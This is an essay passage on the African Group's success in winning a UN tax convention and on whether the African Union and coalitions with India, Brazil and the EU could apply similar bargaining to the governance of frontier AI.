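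This time the richer states resisted. ICIJ's *UN votes to create historic global tax convention* describes EU and British attempts to defeat the proposal in November 2023. The Assembly's economic committee, in which every UN member has a vote, approved it anyway, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions, Including Texts on International Tax Cooperation*. The full Assembly adopted it a month later in a 2023 resolution with the same title as the first. Governments wrote the treaty's terms of reference in 2024, according to a UN General Assembly report from that August. The economic committee endorsed them in November, according to the UN General Assembly's *Macroeconomic policy questions* (2024), and the Assembly adopted them in its December 2024 resolution.

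| Date | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2023 | Economic committee, to start work on a convention | 125 | 48 | 9 |
| 22 December 2023 | General Assembly, same proposal | 111 | 46 | 10 |
| 16 August 2024 | Drafting committee, terms of reference | 110 | 8 | 44 |
| 27 November 2024 | Economic committee, terms of reference | 125 | 9 | 46 |
| 24 December 2024 | General Assembly, same proposal | 119 | 9 | 43 |

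The opposition gave way less than the fall in votes against, from 48 to 9, suggests. In August 2024 Britain, Canada and the EU proposed five amendments to the terms of reference. None won more than 50 votes, and at least 103 states voted against each one. In November, 48 states, including every EU member, still opposed the paragraph that adopted the terms of reference, but most of them abstained on the resolution as a whole. They had lost the argument over whether to negotiate and wanted to influence the talks.

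The United States withdrew from the negotiations in February 2025, when the negotiating committee held its first meeting, and said it intended to reject and oppose the outcome, according to PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026). IISD's *Inside the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* reports that the other countries continued and agreed to write two protocols alongside the convention. One covers cross-border services and the other covers tax disputes.

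### What the draft treaty says

Delegates received the first full draft, with 26 articles, on 21 July 2026, according to Auz's *From principles to plumbing*. A revised draft followed on 16 November, two weeks before the sixth round of talks opened in Nairobi. CESR's *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* says the revised draft meets some of the governments' demands but leaves several of the most important questions open.

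Article 5, on which countries may tax what, matters most to the African Group. In January, the United Nations' *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026) stated that countries where companies create value, find customers or earn revenue "have a right to tax". Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), which the campaign group updates during the talks, reports that Pakistan's delegates told the Nairobi meeting that the revised draft grants no such right. On behalf of the African Group, Kenya proposed new wording that included a commitment on the right to tax. Sierra Leone was just as unhappy with Article 6, on taxing very rich people, because in its view the article only "ensures effective discussion about taxation".

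African and European governments also disagree about existing tax treaties, many of which follow the OECD model. Article 21 of the July draft would require countries to take "progressive and meaningful steps" to bring these treaties into line with the convention. Many European governments oppose any duty to reopen the treaties, while the African Group and India argue that the convention would change little without such a duty.

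The services protocol raises a similar problem. It would let countries tax payments for foreign services, including automated digital services, even if the seller has no office there. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports that the official leading those talks threatened to decide by majority if consensus failed. Some European delegates responded by asking for the right to choose which of their existing treaties the protocol would change. China, which voted with the African Group in 2024, also wants flexibility on this point.

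Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) judged the August round an important procedural gain but not a breakthrough on substance. The November draft suggests the assessment was right. The negotiators plan three more sessions in the first half of 2027 and a General Assembly vote that September, according to Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?*. Each government would then have to decide whether to ratify.

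### Why the bloc held together

The African diplomats in New York had a common position before the vote, and specialists who could defend it, because their governments had worked on international tax for years. The governments founded the African Tax Administration Forum, which gives its members technical advice, in 2009. In 2015 a panel led by Thabo Mbeki, the former South African president, estimated that Africa was losing more than $50bn a year through illicit financial flows, which include tax evasion and aggressive tax avoidance by companies. African finance ministers adopted a resolution on these flows in May 2022, and the draft that Nigeria introduced at the UN General Assembly later that year cites their resolution.

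The group has also kept to that position when different countries have spoken for it. Nigeria introduced the resolutions, and Zambia defended the treaty's objectives in August 2026, according to Global Alliance for Tax Justice's *Updates from the fifth session of the historic Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2026). An Egyptian official, Ramy Youssef, chaired the committee that wrote the terms of reference.

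Votes from states outside Africa gave the African Group a safe majority. In the November 2024 vote on the whole resolution, 50 African states voted in favour and none voted against or abstained. The vote on the paragraph adopting the terms of reference was closer. The 49 African votes in favour would have beaten the 48 votes against by only one, but 70 other states, including India, Brazil and China, also voted in favour. The South Centre (2023), a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, says it actively supported the process, and the G-24 (2023), which represents developing countries on international finance, welcomed the decision to negotiate a convention.

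African governments also gave up very little by voting for a negotiation. No government had to forgo export revenue, as Congo's did when it stopped selling cobalt, and no patient had to lose treatment. The terms of reference let a country join the convention without joining a protocol it dislikes. In the game between two mineral producers, each government could earn more by making a separate deal. A government that abandoned the tax campaign had much less to gain, unless a richer state offered it aid or a trade concession for its vote.

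Common positions are easiest to reach on questions like this. Akum (2026) notes in *Africa in Demand* that African states won another Assembly resolution in September 2026, which encourages map projections that show the continent's true size. The resolution has symbolic value but requires almost nothing of anybody. Akum thinks African governments need to agree on more common positions if they want to turn their numbers into greater influence. Speakers at a 2025 conference in Addis Ababa, summarised in Chatham House's *Africa's rising influence* (2025), called the UN the place where Africa is strongest, but they also wanted more coherence among African governments before collective action on subjects such as AI governance.

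### What a majority can't do

A majority can decide what governments negotiate about and can adopt a text, but a treaty binds only the states that choose to join it. The African Group needed at most 97 votes to open the tax talks, but a vote cannot oblige the United States to change how it taxes Microsoft. In January 2026, the countries in the OECD's tax talks even agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of a global minimum tax whose rules the United States had helped to write.

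African governments have much more leverage over tax than over AI because they can collect some of the money themselves. A Kenyan company that pays for foreign software can withhold tax from the payment and send it to the Kenyan treasury. The United States has income tax treaties with only four African countries (Egypt, Morocco, South Africa and Tunisia), so no American treaty forbids such a tax in most of the continent. Kenya already treats 10% of a foreign digital company's Kenyan sales as profit and taxes that at 30%, which amounts to 3% of sales. A UN convention without the United States could still help by giving many countries the same rules, so that no government faces American retaliation alone.

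PwC reports that several developing countries want the services protocol to mention AI explicitly. Africa might contribute $250m to every $10bn in AI revenue. A 5% tax on that $250m would raise $12.5m a year, about four times the cost of the thirty-person testing team described earlier. African governments could then afford to find dangerous flaws in foreign models, but the tax would give them no power to have the flaws fixed.

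### Applying the strategy to frontier AI

A campaign for an AI treaty could use the same forum and many of the same allies, but the industry is very different.

| | Taxing multinationals | Governing frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Thousands, based in dozens of countries | A few, mostly in the United States and China |
| Where control lies | Partly where customers are, since they can withhold tax | Mostly where developers train and store their models |
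| Urgency | Delay costs money every year | New models can create new risks within months |
| Verification | Accounts, bank records and audits | Tests, and access to models and data centres |
| Value without the United States or China | High for tax on local payments | High for purchasing terms, low for training and release |

Because so few companies develop frontier AI, a treaty on it would be easier to monitor than the tax convention but much easier to undermine. If the United States stays out of the tax convention, the parties can still cooperate on taxing German, Japanese and Indian multinationals, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would cover hardly any frontier developers. Kenya can withhold tax from a payment to an American company, but it has no comparable power over a training run in Texas.

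Delay also does less harm in tax reform than in AI regulation. *UN-Steuerkonferenz* cites a Tax Justice Network estimate that countries lose $583bn a year to tax avoidance and evasion, so five years of talks are expensive. But a late treaty can still protect future revenue, and a tax authority that finds an error can often send a bill for earlier years. OpenAI launched ChatGPT a month before the Assembly passed the first tax resolution. If the final vote is on time, nearly five years will have passed, and ratification will add more. An AI treaty negotiated at that pace would need to let its members update the technical rules without negotiating another treaty, because the original rules would be out of date before they applied.

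Compliance with AI rules is also harder to verify than compliance with tax rules. Tax officials can compare a company's accounts with its bank records, and they have exchanged such information across borders for decades. No comparable system exists for checking how a developer trained a model or what the model can do. African testers can question a public chatbot from anywhere, but they would need the developer's permission to examine a model before release. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testers would need that access beforehand, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

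### Whether a treaty needs the great powers

In Internazionale's *Un accordo sulle tasse può cambiare il mondo* (2026), the French economist Thomas Piketty argues that the tax convention will apply even if the United States refuses to take part, because the global majority won't give rich countries a veto. He contrasts it with the UN climate convention, where the need for unanimity has prevented binding decisions on money for poorer countries. The South Centre's *SC Inputs on Workstream I* (2026) calls for simple majorities to decide future protocols and amendments as well. European governments that opposed the negotiations in 2023 now send delegates to argue over single words, which suggests that they, like Piketty, expect the treaty to matter.

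Valori's more sceptical account points out that the UN cannot enforce what a majority adopts. Some experts it cites fear a "fiscal jungle", in which poorer countries apply one set of rules and richer countries another, while companies refuse to follow principles under which they could be taxed twice. European delegates may also be using the talks to weaken the text. If they win broad opt-outs, the African Group could get its treaty while the old rules still apply between most of the countries that matter.

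Nuclear weapons are a worrying precedent for AI because a few states control both. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it took effect in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The treaty may strengthen the stigma against the weapons, but its members have no market they could close to the nuclear-armed states. AI developers, however, want to sell to the countries that would join an AI treaty.

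Excluding China, the 125 states that backed the tax talks in November 2024 produce roughly a fifth of world GDP, slightly more than the EU. If they required the same safety documents from every AI supplier, developers would have good reason to provide them. The states could also share test results and let their citizens sue in local courts over harm from AI. But they would need officials able to enforce those terms, and the group includes governments as different as India, Russia and Brazil. Even a united group would struggle to delay a model's release worldwide, since a developer could launch it first in the United States.

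## The African Union's attempt to negotiate as one on AI

African finance ministers agreed on a common position on tax before their diplomats asked the UN to vote on it. African governments have no such position on frontier AI, and the African Union is the obvious body to write one. It already has an AI strategy, and by May 2026 it had named Ethiopia's prime minister its champion on AI. Whether this gives African states bargaining power depends on what the AU can make its members do and what it asks of others.

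### What the AU can decide

Heads of state and government meet in the Assembly, the AU's highest authority. They decide by consensus, or by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, though they rarely force a vote on policy. Foreign ministers sit on the Executive Council, which prepares the Assembly's decisions and takes some itself. The AU Commission in Addis Ababa is the secretariat. Its officials can draft a common position and argue for it abroad, but they need governments to authorise it. Unlike the European Commission on trade, they have no standing power to negotiate for members.

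At the UN, the AU is an observer that can speak but not vote, so it needs the African Group to advance its positions in the General Assembly. The AU has had its own seat in the G20 since 2023.

AU regulations and directives bind members, while declarations, resolutions and recommendations only guide them. The Assembly can in theory sanction a member that ignores a binding decision, for example by cutting its transport links with other members, but it has mostly sanctioned governments that took power in coups or fell behind on their contributions. Okolo and Raji describe the AI strategy as "non-binding guidance" that could prepare the way for a binding regional instrument.

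The AU spends roughly $600m a year. Members contribute less than half of this, and foreign partners, above all the EU, pay for most of its programmes. In 2016 African leaders agreed to finance the AU with a 0.2% levy on imports, but most members have not introduced it. China paid for the AU's headquarters, which opened in 2012. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that data from the building's computers had been going to Shanghai every night, which Chinese and AU officials denied. AU officials can criticise a partner that funds the AU, but they would struggle to get that partner to fund a campaign against its own companies.

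The AU can still agree on a detailed common position when its members want one. In January 2024 its Peace and Security Council adopted a position on how international law applies to cyberspace, which African diplomats can now use in UN talks. Agreement was relatively easy because the position interprets law that already binds states, and no member had to give up income or investment to support it.

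### The Continental AI Strategy

AU officials were discussing a shared approach to AI well before ChatGPT. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025), an analysis for the Bennett School, records a 2018 proposal for a pan-African charter on ethical AI. A proposal for a working group to study a common African position followed in 2019.

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy covers 2025 to 2030 and deals mainly with development, but it also discusses advanced AI. It calls for the AU Commission to lead African participation in debates about AI governance, including "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It also proposes an annual conference on AI safety and security, and workshops to agree on African positions before major international meetings.

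In the strategy's call for action, the AU asks companies to "support Africa's effort to build its datasets, computing capabilities, AI skills and research". It makes a similar request to foreign development partners, which also covers reducing AI's risks to society. Neither request mentions how a developer should test or release a model. A developer could provide the investment and assistance the AU asked for without changing its safety practices.

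The timetable is slow by the industry's standards. The AU planned to spend 2025 and 2026 setting up governance frameworks and raising money, review its progress in 2027, and begin the core projects in 2028. Developers will probably have replaced their current models several times by then.

### The Kigali declaration and the Africa AI Council

On 4 April 2025, African ministers and officials signed a declaration on AI in Kigali, Rwanda. The text in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 states as endorsing it, though some accounts say 49. It also lists the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 governments that admits companies as members too. The declaration is Africa's broadest statement on AI, but the list does not include the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has the largest share of the world's cobalt, or Tanzania.

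The signatories made promises only on their own behalf and asked nothing of frontier developers or foreign governments. They promised to train specialists, share data, build computing centres across the continent and establish a $60bn fund, which is about a hundred times the AU's annual spending. They named no contributors to the fund and set no deadline for it. The closest they came to setting a condition was promising an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, which could reduce foreign suppliers' sales. Governments could turn this into a safety requirement, for instance by preferring models tested in local languages wherever no African product exists.

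The signatories also endorsed the Africa AI Council in principle, according to The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025), which adds that the Gates Foundation supported the declaration's launch. The council comes under Smart Africa's steering committee, which the AU Commission chairs jointly with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Tech Labari's *Africa Launches Landmark AI Declaration at Global Summit in Kigali* (2025) reports that the council is meant to help shape "Africa's position within the global AI economy" and would focus on sectors such as health, education and agriculture. The declaration gives the council no power over members and sets out no demands for it to make of developers or foreign governments.

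The council could still help officials prepare for negotiations. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, a research group, credits it with bringing in parts of government that seldom join discussions about technology. But the council's responsibilities overlap with the AU Commission's, since the strategy gives the commission the lead in global AI talks. A developer that wanted to discuss safety testing with African states as a group would not know which body to approach.

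### Abiy Ahmed as champion

AU champions are national leaders who promote a subject to other leaders and foreign partners, but they have no authority to commit other member states. Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* (2026) reports that Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, became champion for AI and digital health, and that his appointment letter cites the principles of sovereignty, strategic autonomy and equitable adoption. The article mentions no request to a developer or a foreign government. It also warns that the AU has a poor record of carrying out its summit decisions.

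An energetic champion can help an African Union treaty take effect sooner. Mahamadou Issoufou, then president of Niger, championed the continental free trade agreement, which took effect in May 2019, 14 months after leaders signed it. The Malabo Convention took nine years. Governments also wanted the trade agreement more, so Issoufou's efforts explain only part of the difference.

Another Ethiopian prime minister, Meles Zenawi, had less success when he spoke for Africa at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009. African leaders had discussed demanding $67bn a year for their continent alone. After talks with the French president, Meles proposed $10bn a year for all developing countries, rising to $100bn by 2020, and African campaigners accused him of undermining the common position. The final accord contained almost exactly his figures. Rich governments found it useful to negotiate with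 one African leader, but he accepted much less than his side had wanted.

African states have not agreed on a demand about frontier AI that Abiy could weaken. He also seems more interested in development than safety. Iluobe and Selvan classify Ethiopia's speeches and press releases as strongly in favour of development with little attention to safety, and rate the AU's as more concerned with governance. They quote Abiy as saying, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". He could persuade other leaders to invest in computing or education, but he would be unlikely to argue for slower model releases.

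### Geneva, the scientific panel and autonomous weapons

Researchers at the African Observatory on Responsible AI, rather than the AU, produced one detailed list of African aims for the UN's Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Before writing their submission, they consulted academics, campaigners, a Ugandan data-protection official and a Meta employee, among others.

The observatory wanted red lines based on human rights, ideally in a global convention, and a fund for computing in poorer countries. It asked for commitments from technology companies as well as governments, and for a way to obtain redress for cross-border harm caused by AI. It also proposed that the UN set enforceable minimum standards for developing AI. Yet the same submission advised the Dialogue to focus on flexible frameworks and best practices instead of "granular, prescriptive rules". These recommendations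 conflict, because nobody can enforce a minimum standard that does not specify in detail what developers must do.

South Africa later asked the General Assembly for a global framework, in equally general terms. Neither the request nor the observatory's submission amounts to a common African position.

African states' votes were of little use in Geneva, because the Dialogue ends in a co-chairs' summary instead of a negotiated text. Even if the summary includes everything African delegates asked for, no state or developer has to act on it. In the tax campaign, by contrast, the African Group could put a proposal to a vote and win.

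*Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) counts eight Africans among the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, or 20%, slightly more than the continent's share of world population. Members serve in a personal capacity, so African governments can't instruct them. But these experts can still influence which risks the panel investigates, and developers would find it hard to dismiss an official UN finding that safeguards fail in African languages.

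Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes as a country and has no mandate to speak for the rest of Africa. The EU is a member in its own right, so the AU could ask to join on the same basis. But the EU's AI Office has staff who can evaluate models. To contribute much, the AU would need its own testers or some borrowed from national universities.

The AU does have one clear demand about AI. Turobov says it has called for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Many African governments have a direct reason to support this. Turobov quotes a 2024 AU warning that armed groups acquire such systems easily, and another AU document that describes their use in Libya. UN diplomats have discussed banning some of these weapons and restricting others under international humanitarian law, and Tombe and Kilungu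 want the AU to take part in those talks.

This shows that AU members can agree on a specific demand about AI when they see the threat as nearby and the demand is easy to state. But the UN limited both the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel to non-military AI, so the AU has to pursue this demand in other negotiations. A ban would also do little to change how developers build general-purpose models, though it could limit what armies may do with them.

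### How much early coordination can achieve

Spiniello argues that the AU can exercise influence by coordinating positions "before international negotiations reach their final stages". She groups the AI strategy with other AU texts, including the Malabo Convention, a data policy framework, and a declaration on freedom of expression. She says these texts allow African governments to enter negotiations with their own shared priorities instead of choosing among American, Chinese and European ones.

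The AU was late to agree on a common position for the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for both the scientific panel and the Dialogue. UN diplomats published a first draft on 1 April 2024. The AU's Executive Council adopted the African Digital Compact, meant as the continent's contribution, in July, at the same session as the AI strategy. By then diplomats had revised the UN draft several times, and world leaders adopted the final version in September. African governments took part throughout, and Zambia co-led the talks with Sweden, but the AU's position came too late to have much influence on the structure of the text.

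More documents would not solve this problem. Turobov examined 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024 and found that most were broader digital policies or non-binding communiqués, with overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination. The documents seldom mention China, the United States or the EU, which he interprets as a way of keeping diplomatic options open. That is sensible for an organisation with such varied partners, but it leaves foreign governments and companies with no specific AU request to answer.

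Spiniello's argument is still persuasive for UN texts. Diplomats often reuse wording that a large group has already agreed on, and a sentence on language testing in an early draft might survive because few governments would bother to oppose it. But UN texts don't bind developers, and Spiniello accepts Bradford's point that rules spread through material relationships, such as access to a valuable market or dependence on a supplier's equipment. Wording agreed by the AU would affect developers mainly if African governments then wrote it into their purchasing contracts.

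iAfrica's *Lawyers Hub and AFD Report Urges Africa-Europe Reset on AI Governance* (2026) reports that 39 African countries now have working data protection authorities, up from fewer than ten in 2015. The report it summarises, by a Kenyan organisation and the French development agency, found that this growth had not given Africa a meaningful say in global AI rules.

### Obstacles to a common position

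African governments have already accepted different foreign positions on regulation. Morocco endorsed the United States' call for light rules, while South Africa helped found China's AI organisation and asked the UN for a global framework. Others have signed bilateral mineral deals that give them a reason to keep an American partner happy. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* (Okolo, Abiero and Musoni) traces how EU law and the rivalry between the United States and China shape African policies. An AU text that satisfied every member would have to be vague about whether binding rules are desirable.

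The AU's preference for consensus makes agreement harder still. Suppose each of its 55 members had a 98% chance of accepting a proposal, and each decided independently. The chance that all of them would accept it is

$$0.98^{55} \approx 0.33$$

A proposal that almost every government likes would therefore fail two times out of three. The true odds are better, because real governments influence each other and many would keep quiet rather than block a text their neighbours wanted. But a foreign power that wanted to stop an African position would need to persuade only one or two members to object, compared with 19 under the two-thirds rule.

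Outside pressure on a single country can be effective. RightsCon, an annual digital rights conference, was due to meet in Zambia in May 2026. Junck (2026) writes in *Rethinking Norm-Setting in Africa's Digital Present* that its cancellation followed reported Chinese pressure on the Zambian government. A government that gives way over a conference might also give way over a paragraph in an AU text, especially if it owes money to the country applying the pressure.

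Some African governments also have their own reasons to avoid strict rules. Tombe and Kilungu describe networks of accounts that spread pro-government messages and AI-generated images during Kenya's 2024 protests against new taxes. In Ethiopia, a former state minister shared an AI-generated video urging the country to acquire Assab, a port in neighbouring Eritrea. Both Ethiopia and Eritrea signed the Kigali declaration. The AU is far more likely to adopt a requirement for safety tests in African languages, which would restrain only developers, than a red line against AI propaganda, which would restrain some of the governments that have to approve it.

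#### People and money

According to the strategy, Africans are often absent from AI talks because most meetings take place in rich countries, travel is expensive, and some discussions are too technical for the officials who attend. The African Observatory on Responsible AI adds that African initiatives tend to start from scratch, run out of money and collapse, and then somebody starts again.

The report summarised by iAfrica proposes a $200m fund for AI governance in Africa over five years. That is $40m a year, or about $730,000 for each AU member, enough for a country to hire several specialists and send them to the important meetings. The sum would be modest for donors, but if European governments provided most of it, they would probably also influence which subjects the specialists worked on.

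Even with more experts, the AU would still need someone to choose a demand, and ministers have little incentive to do so while computing, investment and skills offer quicker benefits at home. A short demand that requires nothing of members would have the best chance of being adopted. AU technical officials could draft it, the Executive Council could adopt it, and African diplomats could use the same wording at the UN, in the G20 and, through Kenya, in the safety network.

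### Coalitions with India, Brazil and other middle powers

The AU would have more market power if large developing countries joined it. The table uses rounded GDP figures for 2025 and the earlier assumptions about AI spending and profit.

| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Developer's revenue there, out of $10bn | Developer's profit there |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU alone | 2.5% | $250m | $50m |
| AU and Brazil | 4.4% | $440m | $88m |
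| AU and India | 6% | $600m | $120m |
| AU, India and Brazil | 8% | $800m | $160m |
| European Union, for comparison | 18% | $1.8bn | $360m |

In the earlier example, a developer that couldn't make a separate African version left the continent rather than spend $60m a year to comply worldwide. The developer would spend that money to keep both Africa and Brazil, and would do so more readily if India joined them. In theory, an African coalition with either country could therefore change a product for the whole world.

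However, the developer would have to believe that the African Union's partners would close their markets. Indian companies and students use American AI heavily, and India joined Pax Silica partly in the hope of better access to advanced chips. Its government would be reluctant to risk either for a rule designed by the African Union. Brazil has been readier to confront American technology companies, as its order over chatbots on WhatsApp showed, but that order was meant to protect competition in its own market. Cai and Guan's doubts about the global south acting as one seem justified here, since India and Brazil hope to build more of their own AI than most African countries do.

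A campaign over AIDS drugs shows what such a coalition can achieve. In 2001 the African Group asked the World Trade Organization to discuss whether patent rules were keeping medicines from poor countries, and Brazil and India supported the request. That February the Indian manufacturer Cipla had offered a year's treatment for $350 per patient, when patented versions cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. In November, trade ministers meeting in Doha affirmed that governments could license other manufacturers to produce patented drugs. The African states had the votes and urgently needed the drugs, and India made cheaper versions they could buy. American officials could not easily object, because they had just threatened to override a patent on an antibiotic during the anthrax attacks.

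The Doha declaration freed governments to act within their own borders. It didn't require drug companies to change their research, which would be closer to a rule on training frontier models. A later campaign achieved less. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked for a broad waiver of intellectual property rules on Covid products. Twenty months later, when vaccines were no longer scarce, they got a much narrower one, mainly for vaccine patents.

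Middle powers might help the AU most by supplying expertise and alternatives. India has engineers who work in many languages, and African and Indian researchers could share methods for testing models in languages with little written data. Tombe and Kilungu recommend that African governments include this kind of cooperation in their national AI strategies. BRICS, which includes Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa as well as India and Brazil, could organise some of this work. However, American officials might treat a request from BRICS as a request from China.

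The EU is another possible partner. The report summarised by iAfrica calls for a regular dialogue between African and European regulators, which is unsurprising given that one of its two sponsors is a French government agency. But the EU already has legal powers over frontier developers that India and Brazil lack. If African testers found a dangerous weakness in a model that was also on sale in Europe, European regulators could demand an explanation.

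A coalition could also start from what developers have already promised. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made voluntary commitments that, according to the African Observatory on Responsible AI, aim to produce more evidence on how frontier AI performs in the global south, including on safety. The observatory wants these commitments carried out more firmly. The AU and India could jointly name the languages to cover, set a date for the first results and ask each company to publish them. This would be much easier than persuading 55 governments to make threats.
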